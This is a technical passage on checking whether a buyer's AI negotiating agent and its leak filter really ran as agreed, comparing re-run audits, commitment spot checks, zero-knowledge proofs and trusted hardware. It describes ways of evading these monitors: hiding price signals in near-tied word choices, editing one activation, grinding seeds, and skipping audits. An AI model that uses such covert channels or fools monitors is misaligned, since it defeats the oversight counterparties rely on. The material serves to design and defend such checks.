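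Checking the agent's own writing also takes less work than producing it, because the auditor can run the model over the finished text in a single pass, as zkAgent does. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents two methods of checking a model's output by re-running it, estimates that this processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the text. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a design for a network of computers that check each other's work, estimates that a check takes about 1 per cent of the work of the original run. Its formula gives that figure only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt, so the estimate is probably too low for an agent that reads a long cost sheet and writes 500 tokens.

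### Why a second run can give a different result

Language models compute with rounded numbers, and the order in which they add those numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

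A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel. The split depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. The same message can therefore get a slightly different score when the server is busy than when it is quiet. In a long text, one changed token can change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, is not always enough to prevent such differences.

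A filter's verdict is less fragile, because rounding can change it only when the score is close to the threshold. But if the auditor's run blocks a message that the buyer's log marks as allowed, a dishonest buyer can blame GPU rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this variation is not random. With the same GPU type, software versions, weights, batch size and division of work among GPUs, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except where a few routines added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The number of other requests in the batch affected the result, but their content did not.

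If the buyer records these settings, an auditor can repeat the run exactly, perhaps even without the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters. But the buyer could try different batch sizes until a borderline message passed, then truthfully record the one that worked. The firms should therefore agree on a fixed batch size, such as one message at a time.

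Alternatively, the buyer can use software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, because its GPU routines, called batch-invariant kernels, always add numbers in the same order. Cankaya reports that an early version reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 20 per cent, while the Chinese company DeepSeek claims that the kernels in its V4 model add minimal overhead. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have adopted the approach. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it and redoing any tokens that don't match.

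*CoRun* (2026) pads requests so that the GPU always processes them in the same shape. In its test, 32 prompts on each of three models gave identical tokens and probabilities whether they ran alone or in a batch of 32. The test covered at most eight tokens per answer, which is short for a chat reply but longer than most filter verdicts. With such software, a mismatch can't be a rounding error, so the supplier can fairly ask the buyer to explain it.

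### Token-DiFR and the shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed their methods for cases where the two machines don't match exactly. The first, Token-DiFR, uses the way most software picks a token. The model gives each possible token a score, ℓ. The software adds random noise, g, generated from the seed and multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and then picks the token with the highest total:

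z = ℓ + T·g

An auditor with the same seed can generate the same noise. The auditor runs the model over the finished text and, for each token, measures how far the buyer's choice falls below the highest total. Suppose "castings" has a total of 3.70 on the auditor's machine and "parts" has 3.68. If the buyer's text contains "parts", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it contains "steel", with a total of 1.10, the gap is 2.60, which is much harder to explain. The auditor limits the effect of extreme gaps and averages over many tokens.

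In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the average gap could reveal that a model had been compressed to 4 bits per weight to save money. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks worse than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. With 300 tokens, the AUC was above 0.999. On a stricter measure that allows at most 1 per cent false alarms, the score was 0.977 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, and rose to 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

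Smaller changes take more text to detect. Compressing only the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on the same Qwen model went largely undetected even with 10,000 tokens if the honest samples came from different types of GPU, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the auditor's setup matched the provider's.

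A mismatch doesn't prove bad faith. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered the same Llama model, and two that diverged from the reference were using an older prompt format. The buyer and supplier would have to agree on details like this beforehand.

The buyer and supplier must also decide who chooses the seed. If the buyer does, it can generate a hundred versions of an offer with different seeds and send the one it likes best, which will still pass the re-run check. The supplier could prevent this by requiring a seed computed from its own nonce and the message number.

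Token-DiFR also limits the signals that an agent can hide in its wording, such as the choice between "Hello" and "Good morning". But a test that tolerates mismatches in 2 per cent of tokens allows about ten in a 500-token message. If the buyer can choose between two near-tied tokens at each one, two messages can carry more than the 14 yes-or-no signals needed to reveal a price. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit such a channel but can't close it, which is one reason he wants exact repetition. If the buyer's private prompt told the agent to signal, even an exact repetition would reproduce the signal, so the auditor also has to read the prompt.

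Token-DiFR provides little evidence about a filter that answers "allow" or "block", because such a filter produces only about 40 tokens in the whole negotiation. The auditor can compare the verdicts directly, but should also compare the underlying scores, because a buyer that never ran the filter can usually match the verdict by guessing "allow" but can't guess a score such as 0.0317.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

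The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. The buyer's software multiplies a long list of activations by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, the fingerprint. The auditor runs the same model over the same text, computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two fingerprints.

Activations contain far more information than the chosen token, so the method needs less text. It detected the 4-bit model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. When both sides used the same type of GPU, it needed less than half a byte of fingerprint data per token, even for the compressed working memory.

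A model can process any text, including text it didn't generate. Suppose one of the buyer's managers writes "our final offer is $43.50", runs the agent's model over the sentence and saves the activations. When the auditor re-runs the model on it, the fingerprint matches, even though a person wrote the sentence. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe fingerprints as evidence of "reconstructability", meaning that a forward pass over the text produces these activations. To show that the model generated the text, the auditor also needs the seed and the rule for picking tokens.

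This weakness matters less for a filter, because a filter reads text that something else wrote. If the fingerprint of message 17 matches, somebody ran the agreed filter on message 17. The match doesn't show that the filter ran before the message was sent, or that the wrapper enforced the filter's decision. The buyer can prove that the filter ran first by giving the supplier a cryptographic commitment to the fingerprint before sending the message.

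### Who has to hold the weights

Both DiFR methods require the auditor to have the model's weights. If the filter is public, that is easy. If the buyer trained a secret filter, the buyer must give the weights to an auditor it trusts. If the filter is a closed model behind an online service, only the company that owns the model can re-run it.

The auditor also needs all the messages, including those about rival foundries' quotes, so the two firms would probably have to hire an outsider.

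An auditor who expects to find nothing may be tempted to skip the work and report that all is well, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues call lazy verification. In VeriLLM, each verifier must submit some of the model's internal values along with its verdict, and an automatic program compares these values and penalizes verifiers whose values deviate. The design assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. For a single negotiation, the firms could hire two auditors and compare the exact scores each reports. This would catch an auditor who skipped the work, but not two who colluded.

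### Committing to the computation and opening part of it

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the supplier to hold the weights. It uses a Merkle tree, which hashes a list of values in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which serves as a commitment to the whole list. To reveal one value out of a million, the buyer sends that value with about 20 hashes from the tree, and the supplier checks that they produce the same final hash.

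The method works as follows:

1. Someone the supplier trusts computes and publishes a commitment to the filter's weights.
2. The buyer runs the filter and sends the verdict with a commitment to the trace, the list of all activations.
3. The supplier sends a random number.
4. That number selects a path backwards through the network. It starts at one output value, moves to one of the values that fed into it, and continues to the input.
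5. The buyer reveals each value on the path, all the values that fed into it, and the weights that connect them. The supplier recomputes each value on the path and compares.

For Llama-2-7B, the commitment added 5.8 milliseconds to running the model, and revealing one value took 0.007 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes and took 12.44 milliseconds to check. For 40 messages, the supplier would receive 136 megabytes of proofs and need about half a second to check them. On the same machine, the zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it, though its proof was 183 kilobytes.

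The method is good at detecting a substituted model. When Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, every path they tested showed a difference. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the activations step by step, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. They tested specific attacks and acknowledge that better ones may exist.

A small, deliberate change is much harder to catch. If the buyer changes one number in a middle layer enough to turn "block" into "allow", and computes everything after it correctly, only that number is inconsistent with the values before it. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. The supplier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 per cent chance of catching the change. At 3.4 megabytes per path, that is 42 gigabytes for one message.

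Anchuri and colleagues seem to claim too much when they argue that, for a model with only two possible answers, their guarantee against substituted models extends to every kind of cheating. They reason that the only possible lie is to flip the answer, and such models would seem to include a filter that answers "allow" or "block". But the filter's inner layers are still thousands of numbers wide, and the single-number attack works there too. An auditor who holds the weights and re-runs the whole filter would catch this attack every time.

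Each path also exposes some of the filter's weights and activations, and because it leads back to the input, it may expose part of the message. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof to hide these values. This proof should be far smaller than a proof of the whole run, but they have not built it. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a Llama 2 model with a related scheme added about 1 per cent to the prover's running time and did not require the verifier to have a powerful GPU.

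### Why the random choice must come last

In a full zero-knowledge proof, a hash can replace the supplier's random numbers, because the chance of a false proof passing is negligible however many times the buyer tries. When the supplier checks only a sample, that chance may be large, because the buyer could fake a trace, compute which part the hash would select, and start again if that part would expose the fake.

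Lim and Yong (2026) measured this attack in *Seal, Then Sample* on their own system, which divides a model's computation into chunks and cryptographically proves only some of them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. They conclude that the random number has to come from outside, after the buyer has committed, and that the buyer must be limited to one commitment per request, because it could otherwise prepare many and pick one that passes the check.

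Their results also show that a small sample is unlikely to catch a single false chunk. In a run of Llama-2-70B with 163 chunks, the system proved the first and last chunks and three chosen at random, which took 21 minutes. If one of the other 161 chunks was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9 per cent. On a smaller model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22 per cent of the time needed to prove them all and gave an 11 per cent chance of catching a single false chunk.

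### How many messages to check

The same arithmetic applies to choosing which messages to check. If a fraction *p* of a very large number of messages broke the rule, and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a small number of messages, the auditor doesn't check the same one twice, so the chance is somewhat higher. If *b* of *M* messages broke the rule, it is

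1 − C(M − b, k) / C(M, k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages from *M*.

| Messages that broke the rule | Messages checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of a very large number | 40 | 33% |
| 1% of a very large number | 300 | 95% |
| 1 of 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 3 of 40 | 10 | 59% |
| 1 of 40 | 38 | 95% |

These figures assume that checking a message always reveals a violation. If a harmless message skipped the filter, re-running the filter returns "allow", which matches the log, so the auditor can detect the omission only if the buyer had to commit to a score or fingerprint beforehand. Sampling within each message further reduces the chance of detection. If the supplier checks 10 of 40 messages and covers 1.9 per cent of possible single faults in each, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one false chunk in one message.

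Sampling works best against repeated misreporting. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would detect a provider that misreports one record in a thousand with 96 per cent probability, however many records it has. That is a tiny share of the requests a large AI service handles. The foundry, however, is worried about a single email containing $41.70, and a 25 per cent chance of finding it isn't very reassuring. If the leak were worth $50,000 to the buyer, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

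Re-running the filter on all 40 messages takes about 20 seconds, so checking only ten would save little computing time. The firms might still choose a sample to limit how much of the buyer's correspondence the auditor reads.

### Messages missing from the record

The auditor can sample only what the buyer recorded, and without protected hardware the buyer writes the log itself. The buyer can send the supplier a hash of each entry as it is made, which prevents later changes but not omissions.

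Cankaya mentions growing interest in network taps, devices that record everything entering or leaving a server. An auditor with a tap could draw the sample from the tap's record instead of the buyer's list. An unlogged email from that server would appear in the record. However, the auditor would need a way to read encrypted traffic, and the tap would miss anything the buyer sent from another machine.

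## What trusted hardware costs, and how the methods compare

An auditor's re-run adds almost no overhead for the buyer during the negotiation, but it can only find a leak afterwards. A filter in trusted hardware can stop the message before it leaves, but the hardware runs more slowly. Jin and colleagues measured only part of that slowdown, because the filter's model and the agent's model both ran on outside services. If the foundry won't let those services read the text, the buyer has to run the models in a TEE as well.

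### Measured slowdowns

On a CPU, trusted hardware slows a model only slightly if the model fits on one processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 on Intel server processors. On one processor, the model lost 5 to 6 per cent of its speed in SGX and 6 to 11 per cent in TDX. On two processors, it lost 12 to 24 per cent in TDX, and the SGX overhead reached 230 per cent.

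Results for GPUs vary much more. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent on an Nvidia H100. That agrees with *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), which reported an average below 9 per cent and almost no loss for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) later found larger losses, as did *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which tested an H200 from the same chip generation. The figures for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). Both pairs work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once.

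| Chips | Model | Load | Tokens in / out | Tokens per second lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch sizes | Various / 128 | 4–8% |
| 1 H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 new requests a second | Not reported | 15% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 new requests a second | Not reported | 17% |
| 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 request at a time | 128 / 128 | About 42% |
| 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 at a time | 128 / 128 | About 26% |
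| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 at a time | Not reported | 39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 to 32 at a time | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard settings | 128 at a time | About 1,000 / 1,000 | 21% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at a time | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at a time | 1,024 / 2,048 | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at a time | 1,024 / 256 | 14% |

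Some of these percentages differ from the published ones. Wang, Waqas and Smith give 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the loss of speed by the confidential machine's speed, whereas the table divides it by the ordinary machine's. The H200 rows are calculated from the time between tokens, which rose by 74 per cent for single requests and 35 per cent for batches of 64.

Wang, Waqas and Smith also report that users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token. But they sent Mistral ten requests a second when the server could finish only about 1.5, so most of the wait was probably queueing. A negotiating agent that writes one message at a time would not face such a queue.

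### Where the time goes

A confidential CPU encrypts everything it writes to memory and decrypts everything it reads back. Chrapek and colleagues found that the steps of the model that move the most data accounted for most of the delay. The virtual machine also adds overhead, between 2 and 5 per cent in their tests even without encryption. With two processors, the link between them needs encryption too, and Intel's software often put data in the wrong processor's memory.

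A confidential GPU computes at nearly full speed. Yin and Wang's B300 lost 0.2 per cent on large matrix multiplications. They explain that the GPU blocks outside access to its memory instead of encrypting it, so it is fast partly because it lacks the memory encryption that the CPU has. Chrapek and colleagues had expected Blackwell GPUs, such as the B300, to add this encryption.

Most of the GPU's delay occurs when it exchanges commands and data with the virtual machine, because these must be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds on an ordinary B200 and 15.7 on a confidential one, about 12 more. They then ran a 9-billion-parameter model on eight requests at a time. The software sent about 185 commands for each step, which generates one new token per request. An extra 12 microseconds per command should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step, which is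 close to the measured increase of 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

The extra 2.28 milliseconds doesn't depend on how long the GPU computes between commands. If a larger model or batch made the step take 30 milliseconds, the delay would add less than 8 per cent. A large model that keeps one GPU busy therefore loses little speed, and a small model that answers one request at a time loses the most. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than the smaller Mistral, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its steps may be as short as a small model's.

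Software can remove much of this slowdown, for example by recording all the commands of a step and sending them as one. In Asad and Grunseid's simulation of a step, this cut the confidential GPU's time from 2.41 to 1.04 times the ordinary GPU's.

A second problem is that in confidential mode, serving programs have to wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. The wait caused the 39 per cent loss with Qwen3-8B. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1 per cent, though it is a larger model and its longer steps may explain part of the improvement. Yin and Wang tried a simpler remedy, a setting that turns the overlap off, and the loss on their B300 fell from 21 to 9 per cent.

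They also found that the relative loss grows as GPUs get faster. The same model lost about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300, which shortens everything except the crossing. Results from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current machines.

Using several GPUs adds overhead from the links between them. The H100 doesn't protect these links, so the GPUs have to exchange data through the host's processor. Blackwell encrypts them, which reduces their bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent and makes small transfers take four times as long. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, so a long reply spreads the slowdown over more tokens. This is why MiniMax-M2.7 slowed by 14 per cent when it wrote 256 tokens but only by about 3 per cent when it wrote 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown, and the model still ran at 94 per cent of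 its eight-GPU speed.

The foundry has another reason to prefer a single GPU. Yin and Wang point out that on a B300 server the host's own software sets up the links between GPUs, and the tenant can't yet verify that software through attestation. If the buyer is the host, the foundry would have to trust the buyer to route the data correctly.

Start-up is slow but happens once. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300 with the standard program, and 8.4 seconds with their own, which sends the data over several protected channels at once. Schambach and colleagues took 1.16 seconds to attest a virtual machine and its GPU together, with the verifier on the same server.

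### A budget for the 40 messages

Based on Jin and colleagues' measurements, protecting only the wrapper and the filter's code adds about one second a message, or 40 seconds in all. The agent's response accounts for 0.78 seconds of this, the least certain part because it depends on the network proxies and the varying speed of an online service. With the fact-checking filter Loki, the added time is about 5 seconds a message, or 3 minutes 20 seconds in all.

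Moving the filter's model into the TEE adds little time. Llama Guard 3 took 0.42 seconds per text outside the enclave. It has 8 billion parameters, like the model Schambach and colleagues tested, and even their worst slowdown of 74 per cent would add only 0.3 seconds a message, or 12 seconds in all. The buyer may not need a GPU for the filter. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that for small models and small batches, a confidential GPU can cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU, and that the CPU's advantage disappears at a batch size of about 128.

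The agent's model generates more text. In Wang, Waqas and Smith's test, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated 50.2 tokens a second for each request on the ordinary machine and 43.9 on the confidential one. At those rates, protecting the agent's model would increase the time for a 500-token message from 10.0 seconds to 11.4, which adds 1.4 seconds a message, or just under a minute in all. An agent that also generates plans and tool calls may produce several times as many tokens, and the delay would grow in proportion.

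The 40 messages take a little under two minutes longer when everything runs in trusted hardware. The buyer's bigger burden is likely to be the cost of renting a GPU for several days to run a model it could otherwise have used through an online service.

A zero-knowledge proof of the agent's writing takes far longer. At zkLLM's speed of 0.39 seconds a token, the buyer would need about 2 hours 10 minutes to prove 20,000 tokens. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), which builds on zkLLM, rounds the time for a 2,048-token pass up to 15 minutes, which would bring the total to nearly two and a half hours. Both estimates assume that the buyer packs the messages into full passes. If the agent has to reread the cost sheet and earlier messages each time, each message may fill a whole pass, and 40 passes would take almost nine hours at zkLLM's speed. The newer prover, FlashProve, would need about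 six minutes to prove a filter's verdicts on all 40 messages.

The 40 seconds is for a wrapper on a rented Amazon server that calls an 8-billion-parameter filter elsewhere, while the 2 hours 10 minutes is for a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The hardware method's security relies on Amazon's signing key, and the proof's relies on mathematical assumptions. The hardware method also delays every message before it is sent, whereas the buyer can produce a proof after sending the message if the recipient is willing to wait before acting.

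### The methods side by side

The delays in this table come from different tests, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Added delay | Whom the foundry must trust | What it shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE around the wrapper and filter code | About 1 s a message | The chip maker or cloud provider, whoever controls the building, and the outside model services | The agreed code handled this message | How good the filter is, and what the outside services do with the text |
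| TEE around both models as well | About 1.7 s more a message | The same, with Nvidia in place of the model services | Also, if every exit passes through the filter, that the cost data can leave only that way | Signals hidden in permitted messages, and physical attacks |
| Web Proof of a call to the filter | About 0.6 to 1.1 s for a short call | The notary and the filter's provider | A named server gave this verdict on this text | Repeated attempts, and messages sent without a check |
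| Zero-knowledge proof of the filter | About 9 s a message to prove and 17 s to check, with FlashProve | The proof system, its software and the author of the circuit | The agreed filter allows this message | Messages without a proof, and staff who can read the cost data |
| Re-running every recorded message | None beforehand, about 20 s for all 40 afterwards | The auditor, and the buyer's records | The recorded verdicts are correct | Messages missing from the records |
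| Opening random parts of the computation | 6 ms a message, and 12 ms to check each path | Whoever published the commitment to the weights | A different model is very likely to be detected | A change to a single number, and missing messages |

The last row uses figures from Anchuri and colleagues. Their scheme is much faster to check than a zero-knowledge proof but can easily miss a small change.

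In a negotiation that lasts several days, the foundry could tolerate any of these delays, so it should choose by the last three columns. Only the two TEE methods keep the cost data from the buyer's staff, and they fail to do so if someone attacks the hardware. An agent that trades every few seconds could not use the zero-knowledge proof, because proving takes nine seconds per message.

### Hardware reports backed by random proofs

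A combined design can use fast hardware reports for every message and slow proofs for a few. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, propose this for networks in which strangers sell the use of language models. The name comes from blockchain systems that process transactions in batches elsewhere and accept the results unless somebody proves fraud. The provider puts down a deposit, and its answers then face three levels of checking:

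1. The provider runs the model in a TEE and publishes the answer with an attestation report. The report contains hashes of the question and the answer, and a nonce. The user can accept the answer provisionally after about half a second.
2. A random draw that the provider can't predict selects about 1 per cent of cases, and the provider must supply a zero-knowledge proof for those. If the proof fails, it loses its deposit.
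3. For a fixed period, anyone can re-run the model and dispute the answer. The two sides narrow the disagreement down to one layer and then to one operation, which the blockchain or a trusted program carries out to decide who is right.

The random proofs address the worst failure of trusted hardware, which is a stolen attestation key. A provider that has stolen a key can forge a report for any answer, but it can't produce a valid proof of a computation that never took place.

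How much this deters depends on the rate of checking. In Chan, Ding and colleagues' model, cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − P) · G < P · L

where P is the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating and L the deposit at risk. At a 1 per cent chance, the deposit has to exceed 99 times the gain. If passing off one unfiltered message were worth $50,000 to the buyer, it would have to deposit almost $5 million. The published procedure may check even less often than that. It makes one draw for each batch and then picks a single answer from the batch, so with 100 answers in a batch, a given answer has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection.

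Chan, Ding and colleagues rely on the third level to make detection nearly certain, as long as one honest observer is re-running the answers. But in their design, users encrypt their questions so that only the TEE can read them, and the paper doesn't explain how an observer could then re-run them. In the foundry's negotiation, the observer would have to be an auditor whom both firms allow to see the messages.

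Chan, Ding and colleagues simulated all their performance results, modelling the H100s instead of running the system on them, and assumed a TEE slowdown of 15 to 20 per cent. They report an average delay of 0.8 seconds with 1 per cent of answers checked, compared with more than 1,200 seconds to prove every answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. But by their own formula, checking 1 per cent of answers at 1,200 seconds each adds 12 seconds to the average, so 0.8 seconds can only be the delay for an unchecked answer. Their cost of $0.07 a query also seems to leave out the random proofs, since they put the cost of verifying one proof at $45, which adds an average of $0.45 a query when 1 per cent are checked.

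The idea may still suit the foundry if checks become more frequent as the stakes rise. Chan, Ding and colleagues suggest no proofs for a one-cent query and a proof every time for a $1,000 trade. The two firms could require a proof with each offer that binds the buyer and accept hardware reports for other messages. That would protect the foundry against forged offers, but not against a buyer that reads the cost data from the machine's memory, because every proof would still be valid.

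## How a counterparty checks the evidence and decides how far to rely on it

A valid report can still mislead the foundry. In some cases the right check produces an error message, but in others the foundry discovers the problem only by asking.

### Nine steps before releasing the data

The procedure below is for checking an attestation report. The foundry should finish it before releasing any cost data, because it can't take the data back.

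1. State the promise. The foundry writes down what must not happen, for example that a message disclosing its unit cost reaches anyone else. If the two firms can't name an event that would break the promise, or if the promise covers computers that the buyer won't put behind the wrapper, no report can support it.
2. Obtain the reference value from someone other than the buyer, either by rebuilding the image from source or through an auditor. This step has failed if two builds give different hashes, or if the expected measurement comes only from the buyer.
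3. Challenge the machine with a new nonce. A report with a different nonce is old or belongs to another session. Silence also counts as failure.
4. Verify the signature, the certificates, the measurement, the debugging flag and the firmware versions. A failure appears as a mismatch, but the mismatch doesn't reveal whether the buyer fixed a bug or removed the filter.
5. Confirm the connection. The foundry works out from its own connection what the report's free field should contain. If the values differ, the report may be genuine but come from another machine.
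6. Check revocation and the chip maker's latest security notices. A revoked key is an obvious failure. If the revocation service doesn't answer, the foundry's software should stop, not assume that the key is good.
7. Ask who holds the machine. The warning signs are a processor that is missing from the data centre's list, or an endorsement that the buyer signed itself. A server in the buyer's own building can pass steps 3 to 6.
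8. Ask what else the agent can reach, including tools, log files and outside model services. The report contains no sign of this failure. The foundry finds it by reading the wrapper's code.
9. Set an expiry. If the time runs out and no new report arrives, the foundry stops sending data. Birkholz and colleagues leave the limit to each party's own policy.

A program can carry out steps 3 to 6 and repeat them throughout the negotiation. The other steps need a person's judgement, and most of that work comes before the first message. For a zero-knowledge proof, the reference value is the commitment to the filter. Because the proof doesn't rely on a machine, the foundry can skip steps 5 to 7, but step 8 still applies.

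*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, has the verifier grade each aspect of a machine separately instead of giving a single yes or no. A grade can be affirming, warning or contraindicated (untrustworthy). The verifier can also make no claim about an aspect, and the counterparty should then treat that aspect as if it were missing from the result. Under the draft, a counterparty need not treat different types of TEE as equivalent. The foundry could send its delivery schedule to a machine with one warning and hold back its costs until every grade it requires is affirming.

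### What a valid report does to the odds

Suppose the foundry thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the buyer is honest. An honest buyer runs the filter and produces a valid report. A dishonest one tries to break the promise and still produce a valid report, and succeeds with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a buyer with a valid report is honest is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20q)

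Among 100 such buyers, if *q* is 0.1, all 80 honest buyers and 2 of the 20 dishonest ones have valid reports, so 80 of the 82 valid reports come from honest buyers. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

| Chance that a dishonest buyer gets a valid report (*q*) | Probability that a buyer with a valid report is honest |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

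In the last row, the foundry learns nothing from the report, because every dishonest buyer can produce one too. That can happen even with perfect hardware. If the buyer has promised that nobody will leak the foundry's costs, but the buyer's staff can read the cost sheet, *q* stays close to 1 even when every filtered message has a valid report.

The foundry therefore has to estimate *q* for the promise it wrote down in step 1, counting every way around it. If it puts the chance of a physical attack at 5 per cent and the chance of hints getting past the filter at 20 per cent, and the two are independent, *q* is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.24. The probability of honesty is then 0.943.

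Forty valid reports are hardly stronger evidence than one, since a buyer with a stolen attestation key can forge all forty. A second, independent kind of evidence adds more, because the buyer would have to defeat both kinds.

A failed check is evidence that the buyer is dishonest, but honest buyers fail too, for example when they install a firmware update late. If 5 per cent of 80 honest buyers and 90 per cent of 20 dishonest ones fail, 4 of the 22 failures come from honest buyers. The foundry should refuse to send data to any buyer that fails, but it shouldn't yet accuse that buyer of fraud.

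The calculation assumes that dishonest buyers who can't cheat fail the check. But some may want the deal enough to run the filter. If they all did, all 100 buyers would have valid reports, and the foundry couldn't use the reports to tell who is honest. It would still be safe with 98 of the 100, since only two could break the promise. The foundry should therefore rely on the report for what the filter controls, but not offer the buyer easier payment terms because of it.

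Whether 0.943 is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose sharing the data would earn the foundry $30,000 if the buyer keeps its promise and cost it $400,000 if the buyer doesn't. Sharing is profitable on average only if the probability that the buyer is honest is above 400/430, or about 0.93. Without a report, the foundry would expect to lose $56,000 by sharing. With a valid report and *q* at 0.24, it would expect to gain nearly $6,000. It would expect a loss if *q* were above 0.30, so a slightly higher estimate of *q* would reverse the decision.

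### How large a secret the hardware can protect

A buyer will spend more on an attack when the secret is worth more, so *q* rises with the stakes. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a similar problem. An inventor must describe an invention before an investor will pay for it, but the investor can then use the invention without paying.

In the model, the invention is worth ω if the two sides work together and α₀ω if the seller develops it alone. Let ω be $100,000 and α₀ be 0.2. A seller who describes the invention expects the buyer to take it, so the seller keeps quiet and makes $20,000 alone, while the buyer gets nothing.

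Now both sides send agents into a TEE. The seller's agent describes the invention in full and the two agents bargain over a price. If they agree, the TEE releases the invention and the payment together. If either agent walks away, the TEE deletes the session. The agents split the gain from cooperation equally, which gives the seller a share of

θ = (1 + α₀) / 2

Here θ is 0.6, so the seller receives $60,000 and the buyer keeps $40,000. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice. The result holds only if the agents act faithfully for their owners and the TEE is secure enough to protect a secret of that value.

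One argument for using a TEE instead of zero-knowledge proofs here is that a proof covers only the properties the buyer thinks to ask about. For example, a seller could prove that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, then deliver an elephant to a buyer who expected a forklift.

"Secure enough" has a definition in the model. The seller splits the secret among TEEs from different providers so that any *k* of them, but no fewer, can reconstruct it. If *k* providers collude, each gains ω/k, but there is a probability p_k that somebody catches them, and then they pay a penalty C. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

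(1 − p_k) · ω/k ≤ p_k · C

The most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect is therefore

Φ = k · p_k · C / (1 − p_k)

If the invention is worth more than Φ, the seller discloses only a part worth Φ. Both sides still do better than with no disclosure.

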